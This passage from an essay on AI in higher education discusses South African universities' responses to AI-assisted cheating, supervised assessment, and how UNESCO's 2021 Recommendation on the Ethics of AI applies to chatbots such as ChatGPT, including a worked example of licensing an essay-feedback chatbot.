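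The university has since become much stricter about evidence. In *SA varsities tighten policies as AI-related cheating grows* (Malinga, 2026), its spokesperson, Rikus Delport, said that AI detectors are not reliable enough for high-stakes decisions because they miss generated text and flag honest students' work. Investigators instead compare the student's declaration about AI use with drafts, version history and notes, and may ask the student to explain the work in person. Students must now make this declaration for every assignment, even if they used no AI, and lecturers must state what AI use each task permits. Lecturers also estimate how much of a module's mark a chatbot could earn. They give it each unsupervised task, mark the result and multiply that mark by the task's weight. If the chatbot scores 80% on an essay worth 15% of the module, the essay adds 12 percentage points to the estimate.

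Delport counted about 53 AI-related disciplinary matters across 2024 and 2025. If Lavery's estimate is roughly right, more than 500 essays in a single year group contained generated text. Much of that use may have been allowed or too minor to pursue, but clearly only a small part of it leads to disciplinary action.

South African universities take different approaches. The University of Cape Town stopped using Turnitin's AI score in October 2025, while the University of South Africa still checks writing for statistical signs of machine authorship. The University of Johannesburg comes closest to Ruttkamp-Bloem's idea of integrity. Its deputy vice-chancellor, Sehaam Khan, told Malinga that the core offence is "fraudulent authorship and failure to disclose", not the use of AI.

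The University of Cape Town's *Guidelines and recommendations for the use of generative artificial intelligence (AI) tools* (2025) turn a similar principle into practical instructions for researchers. Researchers should name the tool they used and describe where and how they used it. The guidelines draw on a proposal that disclosure is needed when the use is "intentional and substantial", for instance when AI writes a section, analyses data or makes decisions that affect the results. Using AI to correct wording is a lower risk. The listed authors are responsible for every error, including invented references, and a serious case can lead to a misconduct inquiry. The university also counts epistemic justice among its research values and warns that the tools may spread a uniform Western outlook. Ruttkamp-Bloem shares that worry, but her essay doesn't include rules on disclosure.

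### The case for supervised assessment

Many lecturers would say that critical awareness is irrelevant as long as students can get marks for work they did not do. A student may understand why a chatbot's essay is shallow and submit it anyway if shallow essays get 60%. Honest students then lose out, and employers can't tell what a degree is worth. Since detectors cannot settle who wrote an essay, the simplest solution is to have students write under supervision.

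Unsupervised marks can also mislead teachers about what pupils have learned, as the practice grades in Turkey did. Stromberg, Lei and Wu report the same pattern in a 30-month study of 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils, where generative AI raised homework scores by 18% but lowered closed-book exam scores by 20%, according to PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores*.

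Ruttkamp-Bloem's position allows for supervised exams, and her concern for autonomous reasoning is a good reason to hold some. She could reply that an exam checks whether students can think without AI but does little to teach them how, and that they will use AI at work even if the university forbids it. A two-hour test also leaves little room for the slow drafting and revising she wants students to value. Online supervision can disadvantage students in digital poverty, because they need a suitable device and a steady connection to take a monitored exam at home.

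Supervision doesn't always prevent cheating either. Pretoria has seen more AI-related cheating in tests and exams, although Cape Town has not, which it credits to strict invigilation. Even in their closely watched experiment, Contractor and Reyes found that students who had been allowed ChatGPT while learning were more likely to break the rules in the test that followed. This casts some doubt on the idea that permitted use will teach responsible use, though these students had received no lessons in critical awareness.

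A university could combine her advice with supervision by using exams to certify what students can do alone, and drafts and discussion to teach them to write and to question a chatbot. But it would still have to decide how much the unsupervised work should count. Roxanne's complaint still applies if that work counts for a lot, but a student with eight modules has little reason to spend time on work that counts for nothing.

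## How do the UNESCO Recommendation's principles apply to systems like ChatGPT?

The Recommendation predates ChatGPT, but its description of AI is broad enough to cover such systems. It can help a university decide how students may use a chatbot, though it doesn't settle the question, and its principles give the university a list of things to check before buying one. The principles cannot compel developers to act. Evidence up to 2026 is clearer that governments have studied how ready they are for AI than that they have changed their rules.

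### What the Recommendation contains

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) starts from four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles, such as privacy, fairness and human oversight, make these values more concrete, and eleven policy areas set out what governments should do. For example, the value of human dignity supports the principle of privacy, and under the data policy area states should ensure that people can see and erase their personal data. Most of the text addresses governments, but it also offers guidance to "AI actors", which include companies, universities and end users.

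Ruttkamp-Bloem explained the origins of the fourth value before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, in *Trustworthiness of AI is mainly a socio-technical concept*, an interview with the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that observed the drafting. The experts first called the value "living in harmony" and combined Ubuntu, the African idea that "I am because we are", with ideas from Latin America and Asia. The adopted version has a different name but keeps the idea that every human belongs to a greater whole.

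In the chapter on education and research, UNESCO's members agreed that states should teach AI literacy at all levels, and the skills it depends on, including reading, numeracy and critical thinking. States should also develop AI ethics courses, with online material in local and indigenous languages. Systems that monitor learners, assess their abilities or predict their behaviour should meet strict requirements, and AI should support learning "without reducing cognitive abilities". The mathematics trial in Turkey shows how hard it is to judge in advance whether a system will reduce those abilities, since the harm appeared only in a test without the chatbot.

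For research, states should fund work on AI ethics, train AI researchers in research ethics and bring in disciplines such as law, philosophy and sociology. They should also encourage scientists to make sure conclusions from data-driven methods are "robust and sound". This concern resembles Ruttkamp-Bloem's older question of whether a program's output can justify a scientific claim or only suggest one. The chapter has no rule on cheating, authorship or disclosing the use of AI in student work.

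### Why a text from 2021 covers chatbots

UNESCO avoided a single definition of AI because any definition would have to change with the technology. The Recommendation instead describes systems that process information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", and lists machine learning among their methods. ChatGPT clearly fits this description, which emphasises prediction and decision-making rather than writing, but gives these only as examples. The Recommendation also mentions chatbots by name in a paragraph on how people interact with robots. Another paragraph, on "automated content generation", says that users should have access to diverse viewpoints, which anticipates Ruttkamp-Bloem's worry about monolithic societies.

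Some principles, such as explainability, fit large language models poorly. The Recommendation defines explainability to include understanding how each "algorithmic building block" works and contributes to the result. This is realistic for a short list of admission rules, but a language model produces its answer through billions of learned numbers, and nobody can trace a comment on an essay through them in a way the student could follow. The Recommendation does allow some flexibility, because it asks only for explanations appropriate to the context.

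### Ethics as a way of reasoning

Ruttkamp-Bloem told TUM IEAI that AI ethics is a "dynamic system" of reasoning about where norms and values come from. She does not think of it as a fixed list that either fits a new product or doesn't. She said the Recommendation defines AI ethics the same way, and the adopted wording supports her fairly well. It describes AI ethics as "systematic normative reflection" based on an evolving framework, and calls ethics a dynamic basis for evaluating and guiding the technology.

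Her distinction between the "what", the "how" and the "why" is useful for judging a chatbot. She takes the "why" to be human agency, which includes a right not to be manipulated and a right to be the person one wants to be. A chatbot could pass every technical test and still undermine the second right if it did so much of the students' thinking that they never learned to argue for themselves.

In her March 2023 slides, Ruttkamp-Bloem adds that global regulation is possible only with epistemic justice, meaning that people hear each other and recognise each other's interpretations of the world. Her example is privacy, which she considers a core right in all cultures, although a culture built on individual rights may express it differently from one built on duties to the group. A government could abuse this idea by passing off weak protection as a cultural difference. She told TUM IEAI that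 a different expression of privacy does not mean less respect for it, but gave no test for telling the two apart. The Recommendation sets a limit by giving human rights precedence over local customs. The slides do not mention ChatGPT, so applying them to chatbots extends her argument.

She has a similarly broad idea of trust. In the interview with Rathenau Instituut, she said Europeans tend to treat trustworthiness as a technical matter of robustness, safety and accuracy. For her it also means respect for users, and companies have to keep earning trust in every new setting. She described a digital doctor app in Tanzania that was worthless at first because all its data came from the Global North. It took almost two years to become useful. She didn't name the app, so the story is hard to check, but it explains why she would not accept a good score in one country as proof that a system deserves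 trust in another.

This is also why she wants academics involved in governance. Engineers can test a model, but she doesn't expect them to explain structural bias or how the AI business model supports the present balance of power between countries. She wants researchers from the humanities, law and technology to work on such questions together and show how their work can help governance, though she cites no case in which such work has changed a rule. The UN's scientific panel on AI is one possible channel. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that in November 2026 the panel pointed out large gaps in how well AI performs in many under-represented languages, and recommended no single path for countries that want to benefit from AI.

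Her most recent listed appearance was that same month. 4TU.Ethics' *International conference on Technology Ethics in Turbulent Times* lists her as one of three keynote speakers at Wageningen on 4–6 November. The announcement has no abstract, and no published text of the talk has turned up, so her earlier statements are the best guide to her views.

### UNESCO's two documents of 2023

UNESCO first responded to ChatGPT by urging governments to implement its existing Recommendation fully and immediately. CGTN (2023) reported that UNESCO made this appeal on 30 March 2023, after more than 1,000 technology workers had called for a pause in training the most powerful systems.

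In June UNESCO published a policy paper on foundation models, the large, general models that underlie chatbots and that developers can adapt to many tasks. According to UNESCO's announcement, reprinted as ArtDependence's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the paper compares the models' known effects with the Recommendation's principles and proposes a procedure for dealing with risks at every stage from design to use. The paper, as quoted in The Decoder's *UNESCO publishes policy paper on AI foundation models*, also suggests that OpenAI fully disclose the data used to train GPT-4 and make ChatGPT give references for factual claims. Disclosure would let researchers look for the gaps that worry Ruttkamp-Bloem, and references would help students check an answer, provided the sources exist and support it.

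The guidance on education and research followed on 7 September. UNESCO urged governments to regulate generative AI, protect users' data and set an age limit (Arab News, *UNESCO seeks regulation in first guidance on GenAI use in education*, 2023). It was also concerned that schools and universities were not ready to check the tools they were using (Beijing Normal University, *Guidance for generative AI in education and research*). In *Guidance for generative AI in education and research*, Miao and Holmes (2023) discuss a possible improvement they call EdGPT, which refers to models trained on specific data for educational purposes.

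There is no evidence that Ruttkamp-Bloem contributed to either document. The September guidance lists Miao and Holmes as its authors. The catalogue record for the June paper lists no personal author, only a foreword by Gabriela Ramos, who led UNESCO's work on the social and human sciences at the time. Ruttkamp-Bloem may have given informal advice as a member of COMEST, but that is a guess.

The guidance shares one of Ruttkamp-Bloem's main concerns. Cedefop's *Guidance for generative AI in education and research*, a summary by the EU's vocational training agency, lists plural opinions among the things UNESCO thought generative AI could threaten. A month later, the organisers of a workshop at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting, named the "uniformization of opinions" as a risk to society in IGF's *Generative AI systems facing UNESCO AI Ethics Recommendation* (2023). People around UNESCO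 were therefore discussing the problem before she wrote about monolithic societies in 2024.

### An illustration: a chatbot that comments on essays

Suppose a university wants to license a chatbot that comments on drafts of student essays. This example shows what seven of the Recommendation's principles would mean in practice.

Proportionality comes first because a use that fails this test may need no further assessment. The university needs a legitimate aim, such as giving students feedback within a day when lecturers take three weeks, and some evidence that the chatbot can achieve it. It should also collect no more data and automate no more work than that aim requires. Commenting on drafts might pass this test, but automatic marking or recording every keystroke probably would not.

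Fairness requires the university to find out whether some students get worse comments than others. The chatbot might treat an unfamiliar African example as irrelevant, or "correct" a multilingual student's phrasing and miss the argument. Lecturers could rate its comments on essays from different groups without knowing who wrote the essays. Students without a laptop or a reliable connection would also need another way to use the service, perhaps in a campus computer room.

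The university should assess the privacy risks before it signs a contract with the supplier. An essay can reveal a student's health, religion or politics even without her name. The contract could forbid the supplier to sell the essays or train models on them, and set a date for deleting them.

These two principles conflict when the university compares groups, because it must know which students belong to each group, and the chatbot itself doesn't need that sensitive information. The university also needs a lot of this information. Suppose 10% of essays by native English speakers receive a misleading comment, and the university wants to detect a rate of 20% among other students. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² = 196 essays from each group.

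When principles conflict, UNESCO asks people to assess the particular case, and any limit on a human right must be lawful, reasonable, necessary and proportionate. The university could ask for volunteers, store their language background separately from their names and delete it after the test. Or lecturers could write the test essays themselves, which would protect students completely but might miss mistakes that the system makes with real drafts. Using both methods, with a small group of volunteers to check the lecturers' essays, seems a sensible compromise, which the Recommendation allows but doesn't require.

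Partial transparency is easier to achieve. The university can tell students that a machine wrote the comments, what it does with their essays and what the chatbot is bad at, but it cannot promise a full explanation of a particular comment. If a student asks why the chatbot called her conclusion weak, the chatbot will generate a reason that may not describe how it arrived at the comment.

Human oversight therefore matters more. A lecturer should regularly read samples of the comments, and a student who disagrees with one should be able to ask a person to look at the draft. Accountability means that the university names someone who is responsible for the service and can suspend it. The university should also agree with the supplier on who will fix which faults. It needs records to investigate complaints, which again conflicts with deleting essays quickly. Keeping the essays until the complaints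 deadline would limit the problem.

AI literacy is the principle closest to Ruttkamp-Bloem's advice for universities. Before students rely on a chatbot, a class could review its comments on a sample essay and decide which to reject. Lecturers need the same practice, since their oversight achieves little if they approve whatever the chatbot writes.

### Can soft law bind developers?

The university can put its conditions into a contract, but the Recommendation gives it no power over a supplier that refuses them. States apply the text "on a voluntary basis", and a company that ignores it breaks no law. Journalists raised this problem at the launch in 2021. UNESCO officials hardly answered it, replying that member states knew the world needed the agreement and that it was a step in the right direction, according to Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI*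 (2021). The participants in the 2023 workshop concluded that monitoring of generative AI systems should be mandatory, both inside companies and in society. One speaker, Changfeng Chen, described binding Chinese rules that already required providers to obtain training data legitimately and manage risks, as IGF records.

Ruttkamp-Bloem has a better reply because she doesn't claim that ethics can replace law. In her slides, she calls global regulation necessary. She told TUM IEAI that the UN advisory body she sat on had made international law the baseline for governing AI, and that ethics is the "first kind of flag" for breaches of human rights. She also told Rathenau Instituut that ethics can change faster than international law, and that values should guide the people who write legal norms. In the essay example, lecturers might notice that the chatbot undervalues African sources long before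 a court decides whether that counts as discrimination.

This justifies having the Recommendation but doesn't fully answer the objection, because a warning helps only if someone with power acts on it. Human rights treaties mainly bind states, so a student will usually need a national law or a contract before she can make a company change its product. The Recommendation's effect therefore depends largely on what governments do with it.

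### What governments have done with it

UNESCO's main tool for putting the Recommendation into practice is the Readiness Assessment Methodology, which examines a country's laws, society, education and research, economy and infrastructure. In a statement to a UN commission, UNESCO (2025) said that over 70 countries, more than a third of its members, were using it. UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) was published in November of that year. India launched its assessment report at a summit in 2026 after consulting more than 600 people and organisations, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*.

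However, completing an assessment does not by itself amount to reform. Ramos (2025), in *From code to cooperation*, made the larger claim that the Recommendation was already guiding national strategies in more than 70 countries. She was running for UNESCO director-general at the time and cited no evidence for the figure. Independent comparison is difficult because the Recommendation leaves each state to monitor its own policies according to its own conditions.

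The assessments are most useful as a record of obstacles. In South Africa, which Ramos counts among the first countries to implement the Recommendation, only 15% of people had basic computer skills, against a global average of roughly 44%. In Kenya, 17% of the rural population had an internet connection, compared with 44% in towns. UNESCO also reports that farming tools in Senegal worked poorly in the countryside when their training data came only from French-speaking cities. These findings support Ruttkamp-Bloem's concern with access and local data, and suggest that South Africa, her own country, is still far from meeting the Recommendation's call for AI literacy at all levels.

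In March 2026, UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation reported that companies around the world also have significant gaps in how they manage AI, with adoption outpacing accountability and transparency, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, Thomson Reuters Foundation Publish New Report Highlighting Gaps in AI Governance*. UNESCO's deputy head, Asa Regner, acknowledged in September that governance "struggles to keep pace" with the technology, according to 杨 (2026) in *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance*.

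Panamá América's *Países de Unesco se comprometen a vigilar el uso de IA* (2026) reports the newest commitment. On 8 September 2026, ministers from 25 UNESCO countries, including Brazil, Egypt and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration to promote and monitor AI in education while protecting children's cognitive development and teachers' rights. The declaration is too recent to have had a measurable effect on classrooms.
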